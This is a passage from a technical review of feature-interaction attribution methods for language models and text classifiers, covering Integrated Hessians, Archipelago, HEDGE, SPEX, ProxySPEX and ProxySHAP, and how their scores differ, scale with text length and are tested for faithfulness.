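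The split also depends on the shape of the function. *The Metagame of Interpretability and Meta-Attributions* gives the example f = x₁ + x₁x₂², where x₂ has no effect on its own. Integrated Hessians assigns 4/9 of the interaction term to x₂ as a main effect and only 4/9 to the off-diagonal entries. For any product of two powers, x₁ᵃx₂ᵇ, the off-diagonal share is 2ab/(a + b)², which never exceeds one half. The size of an Integrated Hessians score therefore can't be compared with that of an SII or STII score, even for two features.

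A non-zero off-diagonal entry is still evidence of an interaction. *Higher-Order Feature Attribution* (Butler, Feng and Djurić, 2025) derives the same formulas by treating attribution as a repeatable operation, and shows that every off-diagonal entry is zero when a model only adds up the effects of its features. The paper also extends the method to three or more applications, but this does not remove the leak. At third order, the product x₁x₂ yields eight entries of one eighth each, including one for x₁ three times over. Butler and colleagues concede that the difference between the entries for (1,1,2) and (1,2,2) is hard to picture.

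### Applying derivatives to words

A language model converts each token into an *embedding*, a list of numbers that represents it. BERT uses 768 numbers per token, so the formula gives 768 × 768 = 589,824 entries for each pair of tokens, and the pair's score is the sum of these entries. The full matrix adds up to the change in output, so the pair scores do too. A token's diagonal score includes the interactions among its own 768 numbers, since these are part of that token's effect.

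Integrated Hessians evaluates the model along a path from baseline to input. The embeddings along the way, such as one partway between a mask token and "bad", don't correspond to any word. Removal-based methods use real tokens but feed the model strange sentences, and it isn't obvious which problem is worse.

The Hessian can also miss interactions in networks that use the *ReLU* function, which outputs max(0, z). These networks are made of linear pieces joined at sharp bends, so their second derivatives are zero everywhere except at the bends, where they don't exist. For example, the function f = max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1) rises from 0 to 1 when both features go from 0 to 1, but stays at 0 when only one does. This is a pure interaction of size 1, but a computer that evaluates the Hessian along the path will get only zeros.

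Janizek and colleagues solve this by replacing ReLU with *SoftPlus*, a smooth curve with an adjustable sharpness β:

$$\text{SoftPlus}_\beta(z) = \tfrac{1}{\beta}\log\bigl(1+e^{\beta z}\bigr)$$

(The paper prints a minus sign in the exponent, which would make the function approximate max(0, −z).) No retraining is needed, and the paper cites an earlier proof that the replacement barely changes a network's outputs or single-feature scores. A lower β makes the network smoother, so the integrals need fewer points, but it also makes the network differ more from the original. In the example above, a very sharp SoftPlus gives about 0.17 for each off-diagonal entry and 0.33 for each diagonal one. The method now detects the interaction, but the off-diagonal entries contain only 35% of it. BERT needs no replacement because its activation function, GELU, is already smooth.

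### Archipelago

Tsang, Rambhatla and Liu, in *How does This Interaction Affect Me?*, divide the task into two parts. Their framework, *Archipelago*, first looks for groups of words that interact and then scores each group. The detector, ArchDetect, measures the strength of a pair by its second difference with all other words present and with all other words absent. It squares both and takes the average:

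$$\bar\omega_{ij} = \tfrac{1}{2}\Bigl[\Delta_{ij}(N \setminus \{i,j\})^2 + \Delta_{ij}(\emptyset)^2\Bigr]$$

N is the set of all words. Squaring prevents positive and negative interactions from cancelling, but it loses the sign. In "never fails to impress", the second differences for "fails" and "impress" are −2 and 3. SII averaged these to 0.5, while ArchDetect averages their squares to get (4 + 9)/2 = 6.5. ArchDetect also gives 6.5 for "never" and "impress", and it gives 36.5 for "never" and "fails", whose second differences are 3 and 8.

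Tsang and colleagues regard averaging over all contexts with equal weight as the thorough way to measure an interaction's strength. This would be the Banzhaf index with each context's effect squared before averaging. They skip contexts where only some of the other words are present because they assume that real words do not form special combinations with the "_" tokens that replace missing ones. ArchDetect therefore misses interactions that occur only in those contexts.

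Next, Archipelago merges pairs that share a word. Strictly applied, this would put all three words of "never fails to impress" into one group, which explains nothing, so the analyst sets a threshold and keeps only the strongest pairs. A threshold of 10 leaves the group "never fails" and the single word "impress". ArchAttribute then scores each group I by the output when only that group is present:

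$$\phi(I) = v(I) - v(\emptyset)$$

"Never fails" scores 0 and "impress" scores 2, which add up to the full output of 2. The scores are only guaranteed to add up to the output when the groups do not interact with each other, and here "never fails" as one unit has no interaction with "impress". Grouping "fails impress" and leaving "never" alone would give scores of −2 and −1, for a total of −3 instead of 2. Any threshold that puts interacting words in different groups can cause such a gap.

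Both papers tested their detectors on artificial data. Janizek and colleagues built a regression task with ten features and 20 pairwise interactions, then replaced the interactions with noise in the order each method ranked them. Integrated Hessians did as well as SII and STII and better than ArchDetect. The test uses only the ranking, so it could not reveal the leak onto the diagonal. Tsang and colleagues used functions of 40 features. One function contains two overlapping groups of 20 features, and each group has an effect only when all its features are present. ArchDetect ranked the interacting pairs perfectly, scoring 1.0, while SII scored 0.50, which is chance. But exact SII would also be perfect on this function, because every pair inside a group has a positive score and every other pair has zero. SII's failure must therefore come from how it was estimated, not from the index itself.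 The function also suits ArchDetect, which always checks the context with every other feature present.

### What should an interaction score measure?

"Never" and "fails" interact more strongly than any other pair in the example, yet Archipelago gives them a score of zero. Tsang and colleagues intend this, arguing that an interaction's strength is distinct from its contribution to the output, and that Integrated Hessians and STII conflate the two.

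Tsang and colleagues' main example is the review "a bad, terrible, awful, horrible movie", which a BERT classifier labels negative. Integrated Hessians and STII give positive scores to the top-ranked pairs of adjectives, while ArchAttribute gives negative ones. The positive scores are correct because each further insult adds little, as with the redundant pair "bad" and "awful" earlier. Janizek and colleagues use the same review to illustrate this saturation and admit that it may seem counter-intuitive at first. But Tsang and colleagues worry that someone who sees "bad, awful" marked as positive will wrongly conclude that the model is broken. They think an explanation should be "consistent with human prior belief".

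The paper also states this argument as an axiom. If a function is a sum of separate parts, the score for each group of features should equal the value of its part. For x₁x₂ + x₃, the first two features together should score x₁x₂, and the third should score x₃. Integrated Hessians fails this axiom because it spreads x₁x₂ over four cells. According to the paper, SII and STII also fail it, but adding up Integrated Gradients scores within each group satisfies it.

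Janizek and colleagues reply that ArchAttribute does not measure interaction. They prove that it equals a *group Shapley value*, the credit a group would receive as a single player. In their proof, a group that does not interact with anything outside it adds the same amount to the output in every context, so averaging over contexts gives the same result as measuring the group alone. They accept that both group credit and interaction may be useful to measure, but they object to Tsang and colleagues comparing them as rival answers to one question.

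ArchAttribute gives "not bad" a score of +1.5 in both of the classifiers described earlier, even though the cruder one ignores "bad" and so has no interaction. Archipelago as a whole would still distinguish them, because ArchDetect finds nothing to merge in the cruder one. The information about interaction is therefore in the grouping, and the group's score adds nothing to it.

The comparison with human judgement doesn't settle which score is better. Tsang and colleagues evaluate attributions by how well they match annotators' sentiment labels for phrases. Those labels rate a phrase as a whole, which is what ArchAttribute estimates and what a non-additivity score excludes by design. A close match may also reflect plausibility more than faithfulness, because a classifier can label a phrase correctly for the wrong reason. The group score is better for finding which phrases pushed a review towards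 "negative", but testing whether a model has learned that "not" changes the effect of "bad" requires the second difference.

### Methods that build phrases

A few phrases are easier to read than a table with a score for every pair of words. HEDGE, the method in *Generating Hierarchical Explanations on Text Classification via Feature Interaction Detection* (Chen, Zheng and Ji, 2020), starts with the whole text and keeps cutting it into shorter spans until only single words remain. At each step, it computes the SII between the two parts that each possible cut would create, and cuts where the score is lowest. A text of n words takes n − 1 cuts, which together form a tree.

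The other spans serve as the context for each SII score. To avoid an exponential number of contexts, Chen and colleagues use only neighbouring spans, assuming that words interact mostly with their neighbours. With two neighbours, there are four contexts. They also tried building the tree from the bottom up, by merging the spans that interact most, but this worked less well.

HEDGE splits the text where the interaction score is lowest, not where it is closest to zero. Words that make each other redundant have a negative interaction towards the predicted label, so HEDGE would separate "bad" from "awful" before it separated two words that don't interact. The paper's term for the splitting point, "weakest interaction", is therefore a little misleading.

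SII determines only the shape of the tree. The colour of a span comes from a separate score, which is the model's output for the predicted label when given only that span, minus its highest output for any other label. This score is similar to ArchAttribute. In the paper's example, "a waste of good performance", the span with the highest score for "negative" is "waste of good". This is a better indication of how the classifier treats "good" in context than a score for "good" alone would be.

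Chen and colleagues tested three kinds of network on two sets of film reviews. With BERT on the Stanford Sentiment Treebank (a collection of labelled sentences from film reviews), they deleted the words that each method ranked highest and recorded the average fall in the probability of the predicted label. The fall was 0.479 for HEDGE, 0.464 for leaving out one word at a time, and 0.462 for a sampled version of the Shapley value. The differences are small, and the test evaluates the scores of single words, so it does not measure whether HEDGE's tree reflects the model's interactions. To test the tree, they proposed a "cohesion score", which measures how much the prediction changes after shuffling the words of a span.

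HEDGE can only group words into contiguous spans. If "not" and "clever" are adjacent, they end up in the same small span, but in "not, to my mind, clever" the smallest span containing both also includes the words between them. The same limit affects pronouns, which are often far from their antecedents.

*Integrated Directional Gradients* (Sikdar, Bhattacharya and Heese, 2021) also scores groups of words, but uses gradients. Sikdar and colleagues criticize the Shapley-type indices for extending to groups axioms that were designed for dividing credit among single players. They also draw on the properties of the characteristic function v, which they consider a better model for the importance of a group. Their method is therefore closer to Archipelago than to Integrated Hessians, since v(not, bad) is the effect of the two words together, not just the effect beyond their separate ones. They applied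 the method to two sentiment classifiers on three datasets and report that it captures negation and conjunction.

### Can an interaction have a direction?

The second difference cannot show that "not" grammatically modifies "bad" rather than the reverse. It combines the same four outputs whichever word's effect is being measured, so the shift is always the same in both directions. In the "not bad" example, each word shifts the other's effect by +4. A directional score has to use something in addition to the second difference.

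The *bivariate Shapley value*, which Aria Masoomi and colleagues proposed in 2022, also reflects the words' separate effects. *The Metagame of Interpretability and Meta-Attributions* describes choosing a target word and setting the value function to zero for every coalition without it. The resulting Shapley values are the scores for that target. With "bad" as the target, the only coalitions with nonzero values are "bad" at −2 and "not bad" at +1.5. "Not" adds nothing when it comes first and 3.5 when it comes second, so its score is the average, 1.75. With "not" as the target, "bad" adds nothing when it comes first and 2 when it comes second, so its score is 1.

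Each score is half of the interaction plus half of the acting word's own effect: (4 − 0.5)/2 and (4 − 2)/2. The interaction is the same in both, so the scores differ only because the words' own effects differ. If the two words' effects just added, the scores would be −0.25 and −1, and a reader would see a directional relation between words that do not interact. In longer texts, subtracting one direction's score from the other still cancels the outputs with both words present. The difference depends only on what each word does without the other, so it cannot show that one modifies the other.

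Lu, Ma and Zhang (2023), in *Asymmetric feature interaction for interpreting model predictions*, object that bivariate Shapley scores are noisy, and propose an index of their own. The score for word i given word j compares how much i adds to a coalition that contains j with how much it adds to the same coalition without j:

$$\phi_j(i) = \sum_{S \ni j,\ i \notin S} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\Bigl[\bigl(v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr)-\bigl(v(S\cup\{i\}\setminus\{j\})-v(S\setminus\{j\})\bigr)\Bigr]$$

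The bracket is the second difference for i and j in the context S without j. Swapping i and j changes neither the bracket nor its weight, so the *asymmetric Shapley interaction value*, as the paper calls it, is symmetric. It is a mirror image of STII, up to a constant factor, because it gives more weight to large contexts while STII gives more to small ones. *The Metagame of Interpretability and Meta-Attributions* also reports equal scores in both directions for its two-feature example, though it still lists the index as directional.

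The scores that Lu and colleagues publish nevertheless differ between the two directions. For "a waste of good performances", "waste" and "good" get 0.15 one way and 0.18 the other, and "of" and "performances" get opposite signs, −0.02 and 0.02. Since the exact values must be equal, these differences come from random sampling (the paper used 500 samples per score) or from code that departs from the formula, so they aren't evidence of grammatical direction.

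Its experiments still show a clear advantage over other methods, although direction cannot explain that advantage if the index has no direction. Lu and colleagues used PageRank (the algorithm Google devised for ranking web pages) to turn each set of pair scores into a ranking of words, then masked or deleted the top 20%. On 1,000 sentences from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, deletion reduced BERT's probability for the predicted label by 0.19 on average, compared with 0.11 for Archipelago, 0.09 for SII and 0.08 for bivariate Shapley. With RoBERTa, a retrained variant of BERT, the drop was 0.43 when random words replaced missing ones during scoring, but only 0.17 when padding tokens did. The best rival, HEDGE, reached 0.13, so the choice of baseline made more difference than the choice between the padded version and HEDGE.

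### Meta-attributions

*The Metagame of Interpretability and Meta-Attributions* (2026) explains a word's attribution score rather than the model's output. The method keeps a word i in the input, removes and restores the other words, and records the score that a chosen attribution method gives i each time. This defines a game in which the other words are the players, and the Shapley value of word j in that game is the *meta-attribution* from j to i. The score of i with no other words present counts as its own effect.

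With Shapley values as the underlying scores, "bad" gets −2 on its own and 0 in "not bad", so the meta-attribution from "not" to "bad" is +2. The heat map is blank over "bad" because the −2 from the word itself and the +2 from "not" add up to 0. A word's meta-attributions always add up to its score, and keeping i fixed prevents the leak that affects Integrated Hessians. For f = x₁·x₂ with Integrated Gradients, the diagonal entries are zero and the other two are each half the product.

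With Shapley values, the method is symmetric again. The paper proves that the meta-attribution in each direction is half the STII score for the pair. The two directions can differ only when the underlying method uses gradients. In the example f = x₁ + x₁x₂², Integrated Gradients assigns x₂ twice as much of the interaction as x₁, because x₂ is squared. The meta-attribution from x₂ to x₁ is then one third of the interaction and the one from x₁ to x₂ is two thirds, which add up to the whole interaction. A cruder method, which multiplies the input by the gradient at that input, gives values equal to the interaction and twice the interaction, so their total is three times what it should be.

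So the direction reflects how a particular attribution method responds to the model. Two methods can disagree about the direction for the same model and input, and no independent fact about the output would show which is right. This matters less if the aim is to understand a heat map already in use.

The paper's language examples use Gemma 3, a family of models from Google, with AttnLRP, a method that passes credit for the output back through a transformer's layers. The paper averages the scores over up to 100 generated tokens. In a prompt asking the model to classify a radiology report, the presence of "embolism" raised the credit given to "pulmonary", while the presence of "pulmonary" lowered the credit given to "embolism". No symmetric index could produce these opposite signs. It is hard to say what this implies about the model, and the paper describes its language analysis as a "systematic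 qualitative showcase of a few prompts".

### The methods side by side

Methods that need only outputs work on any model that reports probabilities, even if its internal workings are secret. Methods that use gradients need access to the model's weights. In the last column, "output" means the model output relative to the baseline.

| Method | Access needed | Symmetric or directional | Words it can relate | Do the scores sum to the output? |
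|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Hessians | Gradients | Symmetric | Any pair | Yes, including the diagonal |
| ArchDetect | Outputs | Symmetric | Any pair | No |
| ArchAttribute | Outputs | No direction: one score per group | Any group | Only if the groups do not interact |
| HEDGE | Outputs | Symmetric | Adjacent spans | No |
| Integrated Directional Gradients | Gradients | No direction: one score per group | Groups of words | No, as groups can overlap |
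| Bivariate Shapley | Outputs | Directional, through the words' separate effects | Any pair | Yes, separately for each target word |
| Lu and colleagues' index | Outputs | Symmetric by its formula, despite its name | Any pair or two groups | No |
| Meta-attributions | Outputs or gradients, depending on the underlying method | Symmetric with Shapley values, can be directional with gradients | Any pair | They sum to each word's attribution, and to the output if the attributions do |

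## How can interactions be computed for long texts and large language models?

An exact interaction score requires the model's output for every coalition, so a text of n words takes 2ⁿ calls to the model. At 10 milliseconds per call, twenty words would take about three hours and thirty words about four months. A 1,000-word text also has 499,500 pairs and about 166 million triples to score. ArchDetect measures each pair in only two contexts, but it would still need about a million calls to cover all the pairs in such a text.

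An analyst who already knows which pair to study needs far fewer model calls. One second difference takes four calls however long the text is, so an average over 1,000 random contexts takes 4,000. If the second differences have a standard deviation of 1 unit of log-odds across contexts, that average has a standard error of about 0.03. Finding interactions that nobody has picked out in advance is harder.

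### Turning generated text into a number

A classifier's log-odds can serve directly as v, but a model that writes an answer produces words, not a number. A common solution is to fix the answer and vary the prompt. The model first answers the full prompt. The analyst then masks part of the prompt and, instead of letting the model write a new answer, records how probable the original one has become. *SPEX* uses the average log-probability per token:

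$$v(S) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{t=1}^{m} \log p\,(y_t \mid x_S,\, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

Here x_S is the prompt with only the features in S kept, and y₁ to y_m are the tokens of the original answer.

Suppose a two-token answer has token probabilities of 0.9 and 0.8 with the full prompt. If masking a sentence lowers the first probability to 0.1 and leaves the second unchanged, v falls from −0.16 to −1.26. The second token stays probable because the model still receives the original first token as input when predicting it. In a long answer, many tokens may hardly depend on the prompt, and they dilute the effect of masking on v.

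This score also counts a correct answer as a failure if it is worded differently. The SPEX question-answering experiments reduce both problems by prompting the model for the shortest possible answer. Another option is to measure how similar the new answer is to the original. For a true-or-false question, the difference between the log-probabilities of "True" and "False" is enough, and *SPEX* uses it to explain GPT-4o mini's answer to a trolley puzzle.

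### Why sampling gets harder for larger groups

Sampling only some of the coalitions reduces the number of model calls. The shapiq library has several estimators that do this, including SHAP-IQ and KernelSHAP-IQ.

SHAP-IQ uses every sampled coalition to estimate every interaction. For a given pair of words, it adds the model's output if the coalition contains both words or neither, and subtracts it if the coalition contains only one. Each output is first multiplied by the index's weight and divided by the probability of drawing that coalition. This is fast, but *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions* describes it as inaccurate, because the variance grows with the square of the outputs, which may be much larger than the interactions.

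Rare coalitions with large weights add to the noise. Suppose the estimator first draws a coalition size at random and then a coalition of that size. In a 100-word text, the coalition that contains only the pair in question comes up about once in 500,000 draws. SII's formula then gives the model's output for that coalition a weight of 5,050. The estimate is correct on average, but most runs will miss this coalition and the few that include it will be far off.

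The same paper proves how quickly the noise grows. With m sampled coalitions, the variance of an SII estimate is at most proportional to

- (log n)/m for a single word
- n^(k−1)/m for a group of k words, where k is 2 or more.

For 100 words, moving from pairs to triples multiplies the second expression by 100, so keeping the same bound takes roughly 100 times as many calls. The paper also proves matching lower bounds, so the growth isn't due to a loose proof.

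KernelSHAP-IQ instead fits a weighted regression, much like the one that defines Faith-Shap. It is more accurate than SHAP-IQ when there are enough model calls, but the regression has an unknown for every group it scores. A 1,000-word text has 500,500 unknowns for single words and pairs alone.

### SPEX: looking for a few large effects

SPEX (Spectral Explainer) avoids listing all the pairs. It assumes that only a few groups of words matter and uses masks designed to identify them.

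It starts by rewriting the value function with a Fourier transform, which breaks a function into simple patterns of ups and downs. For masked text, there is one pattern for each group of words T. The pattern is +1 when an even number of the group's words are present and −1 when an odd number are:

$$v(S) = \sum_{T \subseteq N} (-1)^{|S \cap T|} F(T), \qquad F(T) = \frac{1}{2^n}\sum_{S \subseteq N} (-1)^{|S \cap T|}\, v(S)$$

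In the "not bad" example, the four outputs were 0, −0.5, −2 and +1.5. The coefficient for the pair is (0 + 0.5 + 2 + 1.5)/4 = 1, which is a quarter of the interaction of +4. The coefficients are −0.75 for "not", 0 for "bad" and −0.25 for the empty group. Adding the four coefficients, with the right signs for each output, gives back all four outputs.

Each Fourier coefficient is an average over every coalition, so small irregularities in the outputs tend to cancel. Möbius coefficients are sums without averaging, and *SPEX* reports that an earlier algorithm based on them failed in practice because the coefficients amplify noise.

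The *sparsity assumption* is that nearly all the coefficients are close to zero and the large ones belong to small groups. Not every simple rule is sparse in this sense. If the output rises by 1 only when five particular words are all present, the Möbius transform has one non-zero coefficient, but the Fourier transform has 32, each of size 1/32. With ten words, the Fourier transform has 1,024 coefficients of about 0.001, which would be hard to tell from noise.

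SPEX then finds the large coefficients in four steps.

1. **Sort the groups into bins.** SPEX gives each word a random code of b binary digits, eight in the main experiments. These codes determine a set of 2⁸ = 256 masks. A Fourier transform of the 256 outputs gives 256 totals, and each total is the sum of the coefficients of all the groups that share a code. If 100 coefficients are large, each has about a 68% chance of being the only large one in its bin. SPEX repeats this with three independent sets of codes, which raises the chance of being alone at least once to about 97%.

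2. **Identify the group in each bin.** A total doesn't reveal which words produced it. SPEX therefore flips a chosen set of words in all 256 masks, so that kept words become masked and masked words become kept. A coefficient changes sign only if the set contains an odd number of its group's words. In an eight-word text with one important word, three flips would find it: words 5 to 8, then words 3, 4, 7 and 8, then the even-numbered words. Pairs and larger groups need more flips, and SPEX chooses them with a BCH code, a type of error-correcting code from digital communications.

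3. **Decode and subtract.** Smaller coefficients in the same bin can make some of the signs wrong. The basic decoder still finds the group if the number of wrong signs plus the number of words in the group is at most t, which is 5 in the experiments. A pair can therefore survive three wrong signs, but a group of five words cannot survive any. SPEX estimates the size of each coefficient it finds, subtracts it from the totals, and searches again, since this may leave another coefficient alone in its bin.

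4. **Convert the coefficients to an index.** The Banzhaf interaction score of a group is (−2)^|T|·F(T), or 4F for a pair. SII also needs the coefficients of larger groups that contain the pair:

$$\text{SII}_{ij} = 4\sum_{\substack{R \supseteq \{i,j\} \\ |R|\ \text{even}}} \frac{F(R)}{|R|-1}$$

There are similar formulas for STII and Faith-Shap, so the same set of calls can produce all four indices.

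### The cost and accuracy of SPEX

SPEX needs approximately C·2ᵇ·t·log n calls, where C is the number of sets of codes. With C = 3, b = 8, t = 5, n = 1,000 and a base-2 logarithm, this is about 38,000. The paper lists 43,008, which is higher because BCH codes come in fixed sizes and a text of this length needs the next size up. That is less than one call per eleven pairs, and all the calls can run in parallel.

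To test accuracy, *SPEX* compares the model's output with the output predicted from the coefficients, using 10,000 new random masks per text. It measures accuracy by R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than always predicting the average output. The test on film reviews uses DistilBERT, a small transformer from 2019, with 20 reviews in each length group. The other two tasks, DROP and HotpotQA, use Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small language model from 2024, with 100 examples per task. DROP questions require operations such as counting or sorting facts in a passage, and HotpotQA questions require combining facts from several Wikipedia articles.

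| Task | Length | SPEX | Best single-feature method | Best method that scores every group up to a set size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 8–15 words | 1.00 | 0.84 | 1.00 |
| Film reviews | 32–63 words | 0.93 | 0.68 | 0.90 |
| Film reviews | 256–511 words | 0.76 | 0.62 | too costly |
| Film reviews | 1,024–2,047 words | 0.71 | 0.59 | too costly |
| DROP | 32–63 words | 0.58 | 0.29 | 0.53 |
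| DROP | 512–1,023 words | 0.55 | 0.48 | too costly |
| HotpotQA | 8–15 sentences | 0.87 | 0.38 | 0.84 |
| HotpotQA | 32–63 sentences | 0.57 | 0.45 | 0.59 |
| HotpotQA | 64–127 sentences | 0.63 | 0.53 | too costly |

SPEX always beats the methods that score single features, so interactions clearly affect these models' outputs. It doesn't consistently beat methods that score every group of features, which do slightly better on some HotpotQA lengths, but it can still run in cases where those methods can't. For generated answers, SPEX often leaves 40% or more of the variation unexplained.

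SPEX finds an average of 370 coefficients for reviews of 8 to 15 words but only 82 for reviews of more than 1,000 words, so most words in the long reviews have no effect at all in its explanations. Long reviews are unlikely to contain fewer interactions than short ones, and R² also falls with length, so SPEX is probably missing many small effects in long texts. The low count is therefore not independent evidence for the sparsity assumption.

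The test also provides little evidence about texts that are nearly complete. A random mask keeps about half of the words, almost always between 450 and 550 in a 1,000-word text. SII gives equal weight to every context size, so SPEX's SII scores depend partly on extrapolation from heavily masked inputs, while its Banzhaf scores depend on it much less.

*SPEX* acknowledges that its method can fail without sparsity and may need too many calls for slow or expensive models. The method also chooses all its masks in advance, so early results can't guide later calls.

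### ProxySPEX: fitting trees to the masked outputs

Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *ProxySPEX*, reduced the number of model calls by assuming that large interactions are *hierarchical*, meaning that when a group of words has a large coefficient, its smaller subgroups tend to have large ones too. They tested this by taking the largest coefficients in film-review and image-captioning samples, removing one word at a time from each group, and checking whether the smaller group's coefficient was also among the largest. On average, it was more than 80% of the time.

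Some of this hierarchy comes from the Fourier transform itself. As the five-word rule above shows, a pure joint effect gives equal coefficients to all subgroups, even if the smaller ones do nothing without the rest of the words. The hierarchy is useful for designing an algorithm, but it doesn't show that the model builds complex meanings out of simpler ones.

ProxySPEX masks words at random, records the outputs, and fits *gradient-boosted trees* to them. A decision tree predicts the output through a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether "never" is present and then whether "fails" is. Boosting sums many trees, each fitted to correct the errors of those before it. The trees act as a *proxy* for the language model. ProxySPEX calculates their Fourier coefficients exactly and keeps the largest, since about 200 were enough to preserve the accuracy. It can then re-estimate them with a regression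 on the original outputs.

On film reviews and image captions, ProxySPEX matched SPEX's accuracy with about a tenth of the calls. Because fitting trees also takes time, it was only about three times faster for DistilBERT and five times faster for the image model. Butler and colleagues also compared both methods with LASSO, a regression that here scores only single features, at budgets of 2n·log₂n to 8n·log₂n calls. ProxySPEX was more accurate than LASSO even at small budgets, while SPEX was competitive only at large ones. The film-review comparison used 20 reviews of 256 to 512 words.

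These budgets grow faster with length than SPEX's do. For 100 words, they range from about 1,300 to 5,300 calls, compared with 31,488 for SPEX at its main setting. For 1,000 words, they range from about 20,000 to 80,000, compared with 43,008. ProxySPEX may not need that many, but its text experiments stop at 512 words.

Trees are built one split at a time, with each split chosen by how much it improves the prediction. They can therefore miss an "exclusive or", in which neither feature improves the prediction by itself. Butler and colleagues confirmed this problem with an artificial function made up of ten five-feature groups and no smaller effects, on which the trees did poorly.

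The ProxySPEX paper gives the Banzhaf interaction score as −2F for groups of any size, but this formula is correct only for single words. Anyone who uses it to convert results for pairs by hand would get half the correct score, with the wrong sign.

### ProxySHAP: exact scores from the trees, with a correction

ProxySHAP (2026) also fits trees to masked outputs, but it calculates the interaction index from the trees without Fourier coefficients. In a tree for "not bad", each of the four combinations of kept and masked words can have its own endpoint, or leaf. The second difference of the four leaf values is +4, as before. In larger trees, two words can interact only if they appear on the same path to a leaf, so most pairs score exactly zero.

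This takes time proportional to the size of the trees, whereas the number of Fourier coefficients can grow as 4ᵈ for trees of depth d. In most tests, the direct calculation was between 2 and more than 10,000 times faster. It also avoids the loss of accuracy that comes from discarding small coefficients.

These scores are exact for the trees but not for the language model. ProxySHAP can correct them by subtracting the trees' predictions from the model's outputs, treating the differences as a second value function, and estimating its interactions with SHAP-IQ's formula. Because the indices are linear, the two sets of scores add up to the scores for the model. The result is exact if every coalition is sampled.

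The correction is less noisy than SHAP-IQ on its own, because the trees' errors are usually smaller than the model's outputs. But its variance still grows with text length and group size, so it can make the scores worse. *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions* recommends it mainly for fewer than 30 features. For larger inputs, it recommends far more than n^(k−1) calls. For pairs, this means far more than n calls, which is vague. In the paper's tests on tabular data, the correction improved scores for pairs among as many as 90 features given enough calls, but above 30 features it made scores for triples worse even with many calls. The variance theorem doesn't strictly apply to ProxySHAP, which uses the same coalitions to fit the trees and to correct them. Using separate coalitions gave worse results.

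Across 54 datasets, most with 30 explained examples, ProxySHAP generally had lower errors than ProxySPEX and KernelSHAP-IQ, often by orders of magnitude. KernelSHAP-IQ was more accurate for pairwise interactions on some datasets with about 30 features when it was allowed enough model calls. The comparison may understate ProxySPEX's accuracy, because ProxySPEX used the same default tree settings as ProxySHAP instead of searching for good ones as it usually does.

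The evidence for text is limited, despite the number of datasets. The language tests use DistilBERT on film reviews, and exact scores can be calculated for comparison only up to about 25 features. The three datasets with more than 1,000 features contain tabular data, and the models being explained are boosted trees, which may favour a method that fits trees. The paper acknowledges this and points to its results on other kinds of models. One of these tests covers 200 image–text pairs with about 60 to 72 features each. ProxySHAP gave the best explanations for a given number of calls, but the correction took about ten times as long and didn't improve them.

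### Choosing a method by length and budget

The table gives approximate numbers of calls. For the tree methods, they assume ProxySPEX's budgets of 2 to 8 times n·log₂n.

| Situation | Reasonable choice | Calls | What it may miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 15 words | Every coalition | Up to 32,768 | Nothing, for the chosen index and baseline |
| 15–30 words | ProxySHAP with the correction, or KernelSHAP-IQ with a large budget | Thousands | Effects of three or more words, which remain noisy |
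| 30–500 words | ProxySPEX, or ProxySHAP without the correction | 300–36,000 | Joint effects of words that do little separately |
| About 1,000 words | SPEX, or trees beyond the lengths tested on text | 20,000–80,000 | Small effects, and effects spread over many words |
| Long text, with sentences as features | Any of the above, by number of sentences | Fewer | Every interaction within a sentence |
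| One chosen pair, any length | Second differences in random contexts | 4 per context | Every other pair |

Treating sentences as features makes interactions feasible to compute for long documents, but it hides most negation interactions, because "not" and the word it modifies are usually in the same sentence. Coreference across sentences is less affected, although a score for two sentences doesn't identify the words responsible.

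If SPEX or a tree method does not report a pair, that is weak evidence that the model ignores the pair. In the middle of a 1,000-word review, "not" and "bad" may interact strongly within their own sentence but change the overall verdict too little to be among the 80 or so effects that SPEX finds. An analyst who cares about that phrase should measure its second difference directly, which takes four model calls in the full review and four more for each additional context.

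## Do interaction scores recover structure that is known to be there?

Even an exact interaction score can misrepresent a model, because the score depends on how the analyst removes words. A *faithful* explanation reflects what the model does, while a *plausible* one looks right to a reader. On ordinary text, it is hard to tell whether a plausible explanation is also faithful.

### Why ordinary text is a poor test

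Suppose an interaction index gives its highest score in a film review to the pair "not" and "bad". This result is plausible, but it can't be checked because nobody knows how the classifier reached its verdict. If "not" and "the" had scored highest instead, the index might be wrong, or the classifier might really rely on an odd pattern in its training data. Telling which is true requires knowing how the classifier works, which is what the index was supposed to explain.

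Tests that delete the top-ranked words, like the one Chen and colleagues used for HEDGE, don't depend on a reader's judgement. But they run the model on text with missing words, the same kind of text used to compute the scores. The R² reported for SPEX has the same weakness.

Jumelet and Zuidema describe two ways to know more about a model in advance. A *glass box* is a network whose weights someone has set by hand, so its behaviour is fully understood. A *grey box* is a network trained on data that it can model well in only a few ways. They used the grey box approach, training small networks on artificial languages whose rules they had written.

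### Three artificial languages

Each language has a grammar that generates well-formed strings. Changing a symbol in such a string corrupts it, and the network learns to tell well-formed strings from corrupted ones.

- **Identity rule:** the first two symbols are the same and the rest are random, so "aabcb" is well-formed and "cabcb" is not. The data contain 1,000 strings built from three symbols.
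- **Brackets:** round and square brackets must nest properly, as in "([])". Linguists call this language Dyck-2. There are 15,000 strings, and corruption changes one bracket into any other.
- **Palindromes:** the second half mirrors the first in a different set of symbols, as in "abBA". There are 5,000 strings built from ten symbols.

Jumelet and Zuidema published results for an LSTM, an older type of network that reads a sequence one symbol at a time; transformers gave similar results. The LSTM had a single layer with 20 hidden units, and they trained it until it classified every training and test string correctly. They argue that because the network makes no mistakes, it must rely on the grammar, so a faithful method should give its highest scores to the symbols that the grammar links.

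They measure this with the *average relative rank* (ARR). For each symbol i, they rank its interactions with the other symbols from lowest to highest and look up the rank of its true partner j:

$$\text{ARR} = \frac{1}{|I|}\sum_{(i,j)\in I}\frac{R_i(j)}{N-1}$$

I is the set of linked pairs, N is the length of the string, and R_i(j) is a rank from 0 for the lowest score to N − 1 for the highest. With N = 5, a linked partner ranked first gets 4/4 = 1, and one ranked second gets 3/4. A perfect method gets 1, and random scores give about 0.5.

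The ARR ignores the size of the scores, so a partner that scores slightly above the others counts as much as one that scores far above them. It also ranks strongly negative interactions as low. In the earlier example where "not" and "good" interact at −3, "good" would rank near the bottom for "not", although the model connects the two words strongly.

### What stands in for a removed symbol

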